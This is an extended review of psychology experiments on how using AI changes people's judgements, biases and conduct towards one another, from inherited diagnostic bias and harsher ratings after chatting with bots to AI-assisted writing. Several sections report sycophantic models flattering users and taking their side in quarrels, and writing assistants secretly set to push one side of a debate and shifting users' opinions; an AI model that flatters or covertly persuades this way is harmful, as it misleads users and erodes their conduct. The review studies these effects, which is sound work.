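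Real people can also slow such a process. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI agents lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while networks that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary results from Gaubert and colleagues, in which opinions became less polarised in mixed networks.

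### After the AI is switched off

A bias that people pick up from an AI can become a norm only if it lasts after they stop using the AI. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias in the face task lasted, and they call for research on it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already tested how people behaved after an AI was removed. Their participants played doctors who had to classify squares of dark and light cells as diseased or healthy tissue. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half a majority of light ones did. A fictitious AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells, where it was always wrong.

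In an experiment with 199 people, those using the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 18% and 5%, so nearly half of the gap remained. In a later experiment with 197 people, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Most participants in both experiments noticed that the AI made mistakes.

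The AI also influenced how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never given advice. In the later experiment, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet worked with it. These samples have no right answer, so they are a little closer to matters of custom than the rest of the task is.

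*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found the effect again with 243 people. This time the AI erred on samples with 60% dark cells.

| Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it went off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any time | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference while the advice was on the screen, but afterwards the people who had been warned were no longer reliably worse than those who had never used the AI. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a similar warning did reduce errors while the advice was on the screen. Information about the AI's errors did not clearly reduce the lean on the evenly balanced samples in either of the first two experiments.

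The 2023 paper describes the influence on people as long-term, but it tested them without the AI immediately after the AI was removed. In the 2026 paper's two online experiments, the whole task averaged 13 or 14 minutes. The inherited bias was therefore observed only for minutes, and in most of the experiments it was already shrinking. Vicente and Matute do cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. A controlled test of lasting bias would bring people back after a week or a month and compare them with people who had never used the AI.

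### Replications and exceptions

No independent team appears to have published an exact repeat of the face experiment, but several have tested the same general idea. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits that fitted strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated and even reversed people's bias, but it had less influence overall, so AI advice may strengthen an existing tendency more easily than it replaces one. Explanations written by GPT-3.5 narrowed this difference in influence. The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so the experiments don't show whether people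 learned anything from it.

The same limit applies to an experiment on hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race, and the qualified candidates had equal credentials. Participants' choices followed the bias in the recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

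An AI can change how people judge without making them less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two designs for a decision aid in an experiment with 290 people. One design recommended an answer, and the other was built around hypotheses. Performance was identical, but people who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence as sufficient, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. This result bears more directly on norms than errors in judging faces do, because a profession's idea of enough evidence is partly a shared standard.

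Results from real workplaces are more mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a recruitment platform who searched by hand produced lists of candidates that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's lists, and fairer still when they deliberated more. That comparison does not follow the same recruiters over time, so it can't show whether working with the AI would gradually change their judgements.

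*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compares auditors' pass rates before and after an AI arrived. The auditors check mental health services against a list of criteria. Among those who agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, pass rates hardly changed. Among those who agreed more often, some pass rates rose sharply and others fell just as clearly. The AI may have pulled strict and lenient auditors towards a common standard, but the figures can't establish this, because an auditor whose standards happened to move close to the AI's for some other reason would also show high agreement.

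### From a judgement to a norm

Each set of faces has a right answer, against which bias can be measured. Norms have no such answer, since nobody can calculate how sorry an apology should sound. This could make norms easier for AI to shift, because people would have no facts to correct themselves against. People's initial bias in the face task faded with practice, and a habit of apologising might not. However, people probably followed the AI partly because they thought it judged faces better than they did, and they may not think it judges manners better.

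The participants also did not interact directly. Those in the human chain saw earlier participants' answers, but nobody could reply to or reproach anyone else, so the experiments gave people little occasion to form expectations of one another or to show disapproval. The financial-manager experiment comes closest to a norm, since expectations about who does which job are part of how people treat one another. But its participants judged who was likely to hold the job, which is a question about what is usual (a descriptive norm, in Cialdini and colleagues' terms). Someone could come to believe that most financial managers are White men and still think that more of them should be women.

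Evidence on moral choices is thinner. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

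Tossell and colleagues go too far in describing the other fourteen as having adopted a lasting change, because these participants gave their final answer in the same sitting, straight after advice that pushed the other way. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from people who revise a difficult choice whenever they get another chance. Notably, the second piece of advice easily displaced the first. An AI that always leans the same way might have more effect than one that argues both sides, but this experiment did not test that.

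People may also change their behaviour because they know that an AI is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. According to WashU, the researchers' university, the sums were between $1 and $6, and each of the five experiments had roughly 200–300 participants. Those who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so when they played again and knew that their choices would no longer train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool interpret this as a new habit.

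This change concerned fairness, which people gave up real money to uphold, and it lasted after the original reason for it had gone. People changed while trying to teach the machine, rather than by picking up its behaviour. This complicates the feedback loop, because an AI trained on their choices would learn a stricter standard of fairness than people ordinarily apply, and could then present that standard to others as normal.

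## Experiments on how dealing with AI changes the way people treat one another

The players who kept refusing unfair offers when no AI was learning are an example of spillover from AI to dealings with people. This spillover made them stricter about fairness, but most research on spillover is motivated by the worry that people who get used to giving orders to assistants will treat one another worse.

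Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this norm leakage. They expect it to develop gradually:

1. A user discovers that an assistant obeys a blunt command as readily as a polite request, and stops writing "please" or giving reasons.
2. The assistant complies, agrees and often flatters, so the user never has to justify a request or make up for a rude one.
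3. Over many conversations, this one-sided style becomes a habit.
4. The user carries the habit into dealings with people, and finds it frustrating when they object.

Research in the 1990s found that people apply human manners to computers, a finding known as "computers are social actors". Gu and colleagues propose that habits now also pass the other way, from dealing with computers to dealing with people. Both effects depend on resemblance, because people are more likely to carry behaviour between situations that seem alike. Asking an assistant to redo a paragraph is a lot like asking a colleague, so curtness is more likely to carry over from that than from pressing the buttons on a vending machine.

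People treat AI assistants differently from colleagues, so they could develop new habits with assistants and carry them over to people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people are less helpful and generous towards artificial agents than towards people, and that the difference is medium to large. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) found that two people in conversation adapt to each other until they reach a steady balance, whereas in conversations with AI this adaptation only declined.

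### Harsher judgements after a short chat

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, gave people two and a half minutes to think up a funny caption for a photograph while they could chat online with a partner. They told half the participants that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was a person called Alex. In fact, every partner was the language model GPT-4, with slightly different instructions so that "Alex" would write more like a person. Afterwards, everyone rated the caption "Im bearly full!" from 1 to 10, supposedly written by another participant called "Taylor".

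People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings. In the first experiment, with 500 people, the difference was *d* = 0.24, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.24 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread). Of the 761 people recruited for the second experiment, 526 passed a comprehension check and were included in the analysis. The difference was *d* = 0.24 for a rating that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for one that only the researchers would see.

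If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.24 has these consequences:

| | No difference | *d* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the two groups' ratings | 100% | 90% |
| Chance that a random person from the AI group gives a lower rating than a random person from the Alex group | 50% | 57% |
| Share of the AI group who rate below the Alex group's average | 50% | 59% |
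| Share of the AI group as harsh as the harshest tenth of the Alex group | 10% | 15% |

Guesses from a single rating about whether the rater had just talked to an AI would be little better than chance. But very harsh ratings would be about 50% more common after talking to an AI, and people tend to remember those. With samples of this size, the true effect size in either experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.41.

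The conversations only partly supported the hypothesis. People were more demanding with the supposed AI, treated it more as a tool and showed less warmth, but they were no less polite. The effect on ratings was no stronger among people with more experience of chatbots, which fits a temporary frame of mind better than a habit formed over years.

Tey and colleagues had no group that wrote captions alone, so the difference they found may come from Alex making people kinder rather than the AI making them harsher. The comparison with Alex is the relevant one for someone whose assistant has replaced a colleague, but the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant makes any difference for someone who used to work alone.

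### Practising blame

Tey and colleagues let people choose their own tone, whereas Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, assigned it, which came closer to testing a practised habit. They had Americans who supervise others at work do two tasks with ChatGPT. Depending on their group, participants had to praise its answers, blame it, express anger or stay neutral. Each participant then wrote an email, without AI, to a subordinate called Jamie who had admitted forgetting a critical test before a product's release.

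The emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile and expressed more negative emotion (2.21 against 1.38) than those from people who had praised it. The gap in negative emotion was about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect Tey and colleagues found. But the estimate is rough because there were 151 emails across four groups, or fewer than 40 in a typical group.

Bernays and colleagues report a clear difference between blame and praise, but none between either of them and the neutral tone. Praising ChatGPT may have made the emails gentler as much as blaming it made them harsher. The instruction to blame could also have put people in a bad mood or suggested that the researchers wanted harsh emails. Nobody in the experiment scolded a person, so it can't show whether scolding a machine carries over more or less than scolding a person does.

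The same experiment casts some doubt on the first step of norm leakage, in which users learn that manners are a waste of time. Independent raters judged that ChatGPT improved its answers more after praise than after neutral requests (3.70 against 2.84 on a five-point scale). A user who noticed this would have a selfish reason to be encouraging, although anger also helped and blame made no clear difference.

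### Cooperation after playing with a bot

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) studied conduct that costs money. Their 4,171 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates.

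Every participant played the first ten rounds against a simple program. The researchers told some participants it was a bot and others it was a person. The program followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a real person. The two experiments produced 83,411 decisions.

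People who had first played with a "bot" cooperated less with the real person afterwards than people who had first played with a "person". Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in one experiment and 0.74 times as high in the other. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, these ratios would lower the rate to about 42% and 53%, respectively.

The second experiment, which found the weaker effect, is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people from the same condition, so two players who had both met a defecting bot could provoke each other to defect. People who had met a bot were also more likely to suspect that their second partner wasn't real. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of condition, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

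Before the game began in the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger also asked participants how much empathy they felt for their first partner. Participants felt less empathy for a bot, and adjusting for this moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, about a third of the way towards no effect. Something else must explain the rest, and one possibility they mention is that a human partner seems unpredictable after ten rounds with a program, which makes players cautious.

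The first partner's strategy mattered as well as its label. Compared with a partner who had chosen at random, a tit-for-tat partner raised the odds of later cooperation with the new person by a factor of 3.11 in the first experiment and 1.93 in the second. These effects were about as large for bots as for supposed people. Multiplying the effects of strategy and label shows that people who had met a tit-for-tat bot started the second game with odds of cooperating about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as those who had met a supposed person choosing at random. The odds were higher still for those who had met a supposed person playing tit-for-tat.

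In the second experiment, good influences wore off sooner than bad ones. The benefit of a tit-for-tat partner had disappeared by the fifth round with the new person, and the benefit of a partner who always cooperated had disappeared by the third. The damage from a partner who always defected appeared in the fourth round and lasted to the end.

### Letting wrongdoers off

Some people will give up something of their own to punish those who break a social norm. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to do so. In the first of two games, an allocator described as either an AI or a human gave each participant an unfair share. In the second, the participant could give up some reward to punish a human who had treated someone else unfairly.

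| Experiment | People | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 19% | 12% |
| 2a (a year before ChatGPT) | 401 | 88% | 78% |
| 2b (a year after ChatGPT) | 521 | 84% | 74% |
| 3 (real stakes in the second game) | 1,004 | 77% | 64% |

The overall rates jump after the first experiment, probably because the researchers changed the choice so that punishing the unfair player also rewarded a fair one. The gap between the two columns is much steadier and corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. It also appeared in the third experiment, where the unfairness concerned time and the later punishment concerned money.

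In *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, Longoni (2025), one of the researchers, attributes the gap to differences in blame. People hold an AI less responsible for an unfair decision than they would a human, so they feel less desire to see injustice punished. Longoni describes them as desensitised. But the experiments compared only unfair AI with unfair humans. They had no group that was treated fairly or received no treatment, so the results fit equally well with the idea that an unfair human makes people angrier than usual while an unfair AI leaves them as they were.

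Either way, the finding could matter for norms where software takes over decisions from people. For example, a manager who assigns the worst shifts unfairly might provoke staff into objecting to unfairness elsewhere. If a scheduling program assigned the same shifts, some of those staff might not object. Fewer people would then enforce a norm of fairness, even though no one had copied the program or picked up a habit from it.

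### Machines that seem to have feelings

Tey and colleagues' participants became harsher after dealing with something they knew was a machine. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill worry about machines that seem too human. If people see a machine as partly human, they may start to judge people and machines on the same scale, and may rate people lower as a result. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, describes five of Kim and McGill's studies, with a total of 1,908 participants.

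In one experiment, some people watched a humanoid robot dance and others watched it do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing hot meals with shakes or tracking workers' movements. In another study, people read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions, an AI that made medical diagnoses, or a plain survey program. Only reading about the therapist led participants to see other people as less human.

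In two studies, participants made choices that had consequences. People who had read that AI has remarkable emotional abilities were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over one from Costco, even after reading an article about harsh working conditions at Amazon. People who had read about an emotionally skilled customer-service assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff.

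These participants only watched or read about machines, so the studies concern ideas about AI rather than habits formed by using it. The effect also reversed when the researchers described the dancing robot as having superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. The robot then made people seem more human, presumably because it had become too different from people to be compared with them.

### Flattering advice after a quarrel

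An assistant's advice can also affect how people treat one another. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or approve of their users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

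Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

| | Felt more "in the right" | Less willing to repair the relationship |
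|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed author | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with those who did not. Repair meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three, willingness to repair was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. This analysis was exploratory, but what people write in a letter is closer to conduct than a rating is.

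The comparison group received criticism, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is relative to an ordinary reply. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people readier to apologise. If so, the same figures are evidence that a frank assistant can improve how people behave after a quarrel.

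Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human did not detectably change its influence on them. In Tey and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the label was almost the only thing that differed. Spillover therefore seems to have at least two sources: what people believe their partner is and what the partner does. Harrell and Traeger varied both and found that each had a separate effect.

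Gu and colleagues think sycophancy amplifies norm leakage, because a flattering assistant rewards curt users. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that approval makes people less willing to admit fault, but they did not test whether it also makes them curter. Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were about 13% more willing to return for advice, so the models with the worst influence could also be the ones people consult most.

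Flattery may also change what people want from their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that this effect develops over time and is not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that emotional support from an AI changed whom people preferred to confide in, even when they had not chosen to talk to an AI. These changes in what people find satisfying would become part of a norm only if people also began to think that friends ought to be as agreeable as assistants.

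### When kindness carries over

Good behaviour by machines can spread too. In *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025), 401 people played an online game in which they collected tokens in a set of rooms. Sometimes a player became trapped, and only the other player could open the door. The instructions didn't mention helping, and it brought no reward. In the first two rounds, a robot or an apparently human player rescued some of the participants. In the last two, each participant met a new player who became trapped.

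| Who had rescued the participant | Rescued a human (third round, fourth round) | Rescued a robot (third round, fourth round) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot | 67%, 74% | 48%, 55% |
| A human | 67%, 69% | 51%, 65% |
| Nobody | 34%, 37% | 33%, 36% |

People whom a robot had rescued were about twice as likely to rescue a human as people whom nobody had rescued. It made no detectable difference whether the rescuer had been a robot or a human. (The "humans" were in fact replays of earlier players' movements.)

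Some of this large gap may have little to do with kindness, because a rescue also shows the trapped player that rescues are possible and how the doors work. Among people whom nobody had rescued, the share who helped a human rose from 16% in the first round to 37% in the fourth, as one would expect if they were working this out for themselves. The pattern remained similar when Hu and colleagues excluded 45 people who never helped and said they hadn't noticed the trapped player or hadn't known what to do. Even so, a rescue may have taught the remaining participants what players normally do in this game, which would still be a descriptive norm learned from a robot.

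Conversation might work in the same way. *Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a registered trial in which people talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that shows high empathy, shows low empathy, or discusses a neutral topic. They then say how many minutes, up to 15, they would spend helping a stranger. The neutral group is useful because several of the experiments above lack one. But the planned 150 to 200 people per group may be too few. If the true effect were as small as the 0.24 found by Tey and colleagues, the trial would detect it only about 55–67% of the time.

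Other experiments found no spillover where one might have expected it, for example from the generous bots in Jiang and colleagues' trust game or the supposed AI in Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game.

In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) found that working with an AI assistant reduced prosociality only among women. They had 158 people solve a language task with either a human or an AI assistant, then measured their attitudes and their generosity in dictator games, where one player decides how much to give another. Splitting the sample by sex and by partner leaves small groups, in which a chance difference can easily look like a pattern. Harrell and Traeger, with 26 times as many participants, found that playing with a bot affected men's and women's later cooperation alike. Their task was different, but their result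 is hard to reconcile with a general rule that women are more susceptible.

### From minutes to months

In most of these experiments, only minutes passed between using the AI and taking the test. Tey and colleagues' participants rated Taylor's caption straight after the chat. Harrell and Traeger's sessions lasted 10 to 13 minutes on average, and Hu and colleagues' about 14. None of the three studies brought people back the next day.

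An effect that fades quickly could still matter if people use AI often enough. Suppose each conversation with an assistant makes someone slightly harsher for 20 minutes, and an office worker has twelve well-spaced conversations a day. The worker would then be slightly harsher for four hours a day without having formed any lasting habit. Colleagues might come to treat this harshness as normal. If the assistants disappeared, it would disappear too, unless the colleagues had by then adopted it themselves.

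Longer studies exist, but they measure outcomes other than how people treat one another, such as how much they socialise. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot socialised less with other people. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to chatbot use rather than the reverse. Gu and colleagues add that the trial had no group without AI.

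Everyday messages are hard to use as evidence of AI's influence because they were getting shorter anyway. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that messaging apps already favour brevity and directness. If people in an office have stopped including greetings in their messages since 2022, phones rather than AI may be the cause. Brevity also isn't always rude, since friends who text each other "ok" usually agree that nothing more is necessary.

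A better test would randomly assign people to use an assistant or not for several weeks, and compare the messages they send to colleagues before, during and after that period. Trials of this length are feasible, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to do a comparison activity for three weeks. To study norms, researchers would also have to ask the colleagues whether they noticed any change and whether they minded it.

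Colleagues' reactions could stop norm leakage altogether. Someone who gives a colleague the kind of curt order they give an AI assistant may get a cold answer or less help next time. Most of the experiments used anonymous strangers, who had little chance to react. In Harrell and Traeger's experiment, the second partners could retaliate for ten rounds, and people who had first met a bot still cooperated less overall. But those partners would never meet again, whereas colleagues have years to correct one another.

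There is some evidence that AI changes how human teammates deal with one another. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, found in two randomised experiments that exposure to AI affected teammates' shared language, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. To become a norm, a habit must also reach people who have had no contact with the AI. Harrell and Traeger's second experiment could help test whether this happens, because it paired some people who had first met a "person" with partners who had first met a "bot". Comparing those people with others whose partners had never met a "bot" would show whether the effect passes from one person to another.

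### Assistants that set limits

As a remedy, Gu and colleagues propose an assistant with social boundaries. If a user wrote "Fix this, you useless thing", it would fix the text without grovelling and calmly point out that the remark was uncivil. It would stay respectful without flattering anyone or agreeing for the sake of it. It would also make clear that it is a machine, especially before handing a user over to a human. Gu and colleagues want to protect the user's habits and do not think politeness towards AI has value in itself.

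They present this as a proposal and call for experiments that compare such assistants with deferential ones, because the remedy might fail or have unintended effects. Existing results bear on parts of the proposal. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to repair a quarrel after replies that criticised them than after replies that flattered them, which supports making assistants less flattering. In both of Harrell and Traeger's experiments, tit-for-tat partners, who stop cooperating when the other player defects, had a better estimated influence than partners who always cooperated. The estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference, but they fit the idea that people don't learn to treat others well from a partner who always complies.

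The case for reminding people that they are talking to a machine is weaker. Tey and colleagues' participants already knew or believed that they were dealing with one, and this belief seems to have caused the harsher ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect people from its flattery. Kim and McGill's results support making the difference between machines and humans clear, because the emotional robot stopped lowering people's view of humans once it was obviously unlike a human. A reminder might therefore help with one kind of spillover but do nothing for another, or make it worse.

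Some researchers doubt that assistants need to teach manners. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* says it is unclear whether people who insult an AI assistant go on to treat real people any differently. If they don't, correcting users would annoy them for no benefit. Assistants that correct users would also be harder to sell, because people prefer assistants that flatter them.

Tey and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, a "cool down" period between using AI and making an important judgement about a person. For example, a teacher who has spent an hour preparing lessons with an assistant could take a walk before marking essays. Their experiments did not measure how long the effect lasts, so it is unclear how long the break should be.

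## Evidence on AI as co-writer and as reader of what people write

In most of the spillover experiments, people first dealt with an AI and then with a person. AI can also be part of communication between people, either by suggesting words to someone writing a message or by reading the message before any person does, as when a program screens job applications. In both cases, people's writing tends to move towards what the AI produces or what they think it rewards.

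Such a change could be an adaptation to an incentive, or the person could have internalised a new pattern. Suppose a job applicant calls herself analytical because she has heard that a program will read her letter. If she is only adapting to the incentive, she will describe herself differently to a human recruiter. If she has internalised the pattern, she will also describe herself as analytical to friends. When the AI is a co-writer, the incentive is usually saved effort, since accepting a suggested phrase is quicker than thinking of one.

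People who have internalised a pattern can keep it without the AI, which is the fourth step in the chain of influence. Those who have only adapted to an incentive drop the pattern when the incentive ends, although that could take decades. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing the AI, or by telling people that a human is now reading, and then checking whether the writing changes back, but few have done so.

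### Suggested replies

Before chatbots, a common form of AI co-writing was a row of ready-made replies under a message, such as "Sounds good!" By 2017, these made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who would see suggestions from Google's system.

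Suggested replies accounted for 14.3% of all messages, and people who had access to them sent 10.2% more messages a minute. The more suggestions one partner used, the more cooperative the other rated that partner and the closer they felt to them. But people who thought their partner was using suggestions a lot rated that partner as less cooperative and more domineering, regardless of how much the partner actually used them.

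Suspicion was also only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). Actual use accounted for only about 5% of the differences in suspicion, so some people were probably penalized for messages they had typed themselves. Causation might also partly run the other way, since someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine wrote the messages. A later review, *Human 2.0?*, attributes the penalty mainly to the belief that the sender has outsourced personal effort. Such disapproval could slow the spread of any wording that people associate with machines.

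In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones (*d* = 0.35). But the differences disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages people had sent and analysed only what they had typed themselves.

In the first experiment, the messages people typed themselves were slightly more positive when their partners used more suggestions. At the average rate of use, the estimated shift is about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary reciprocity could explain this, because people tend to answer a cheerful message cheerfully, whoever wrote it.

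### Writing assistants with an opinion

Language models can suggest whole arguments, which gives them more scope to influence the writer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that continued their sentences whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

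People who wrote with an AI assistant that favored one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that side in a given sentence. The average opinion in their posts shifted by about half a standard deviation. Saved effort explains some of this shift, because it was largest among people who finished quickly. But people who spent four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

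The survey after the writing task is better evidence of internalisation, because agreeing with the assistant no longer saved effort. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those with an assistant favourable to it. The effects on survey answers were *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the writing. Much of the assistant's influence on the writing therefore did not carry over to the survey, even in the same session.

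Most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% said so. To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. The suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out their own ideas. The writers then spent their time judging and elaborating on the suggested ideas, and felt in control because they could always edit the text.

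Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that topics the assistant suggested tended to appear in the final essay, even after they allowed for text that people accepted directly. This is weaker evidence of the assistant's influence than it seems, because the assistant predicts what might come next from what the writer has already typed, and so will sometimes suggest a topic the writer was about to raise anyway.

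A later pair of experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addresses some of these doubts. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote with an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Another read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. The assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale and had more effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

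The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may differ from the control group. But in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started out further from the assistant's view, so their initial views would be less likely to explain the shift.

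The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Vicente and Matute's medical task, by contrast, a warning did seem to help once the AI was off. That task had right answers, so people who had been warned had something to check the advice against.

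According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This would at least let writers form some ideas before they see suggestions, though the experiments did not test the practice.

The researchers set up all of these assistants to argue one side. An ordinary assistant leans less consistently, so its effect on any one opinion is probably smaller. The researchers also measured opinions in the same session as the writing. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks, or whether it grows if someone writes with the same assistant every day.

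### What readers conclude about writers

AI could also change what people believe about one another without changing any writer's mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had produced.

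When writers used AI, they seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme in their opinions (4.5 points) and much more informative (23.4 points). They also seemed friendlier, less angry, better educated and richer. The three models changed impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, which is good evidence that they share a prior.

AI also made the writers seem more alike, because it changed readers' impressions of hesitant writers much more than of confident ones. Someone who reads a page of such comments could conclude that everybody else is sure of their opinion, and that it would be odd to sound unsure. In Bicchieri's terms, the reader's empirical expectations would have changed, even though no writer had become more confident. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether readers draw conclusions about the public as a whole. With 8,798 more readers, they found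 that people trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more.

Writers said they disliked the idea of seeming more extreme than they were, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. They had already written their own paragraph, so saved effort can't explain that preference. Warning them about the distortions did not reliably change either figure. In an experiment that altered the AI instead, the changes that made writers seem less extreme also made them like the text less.

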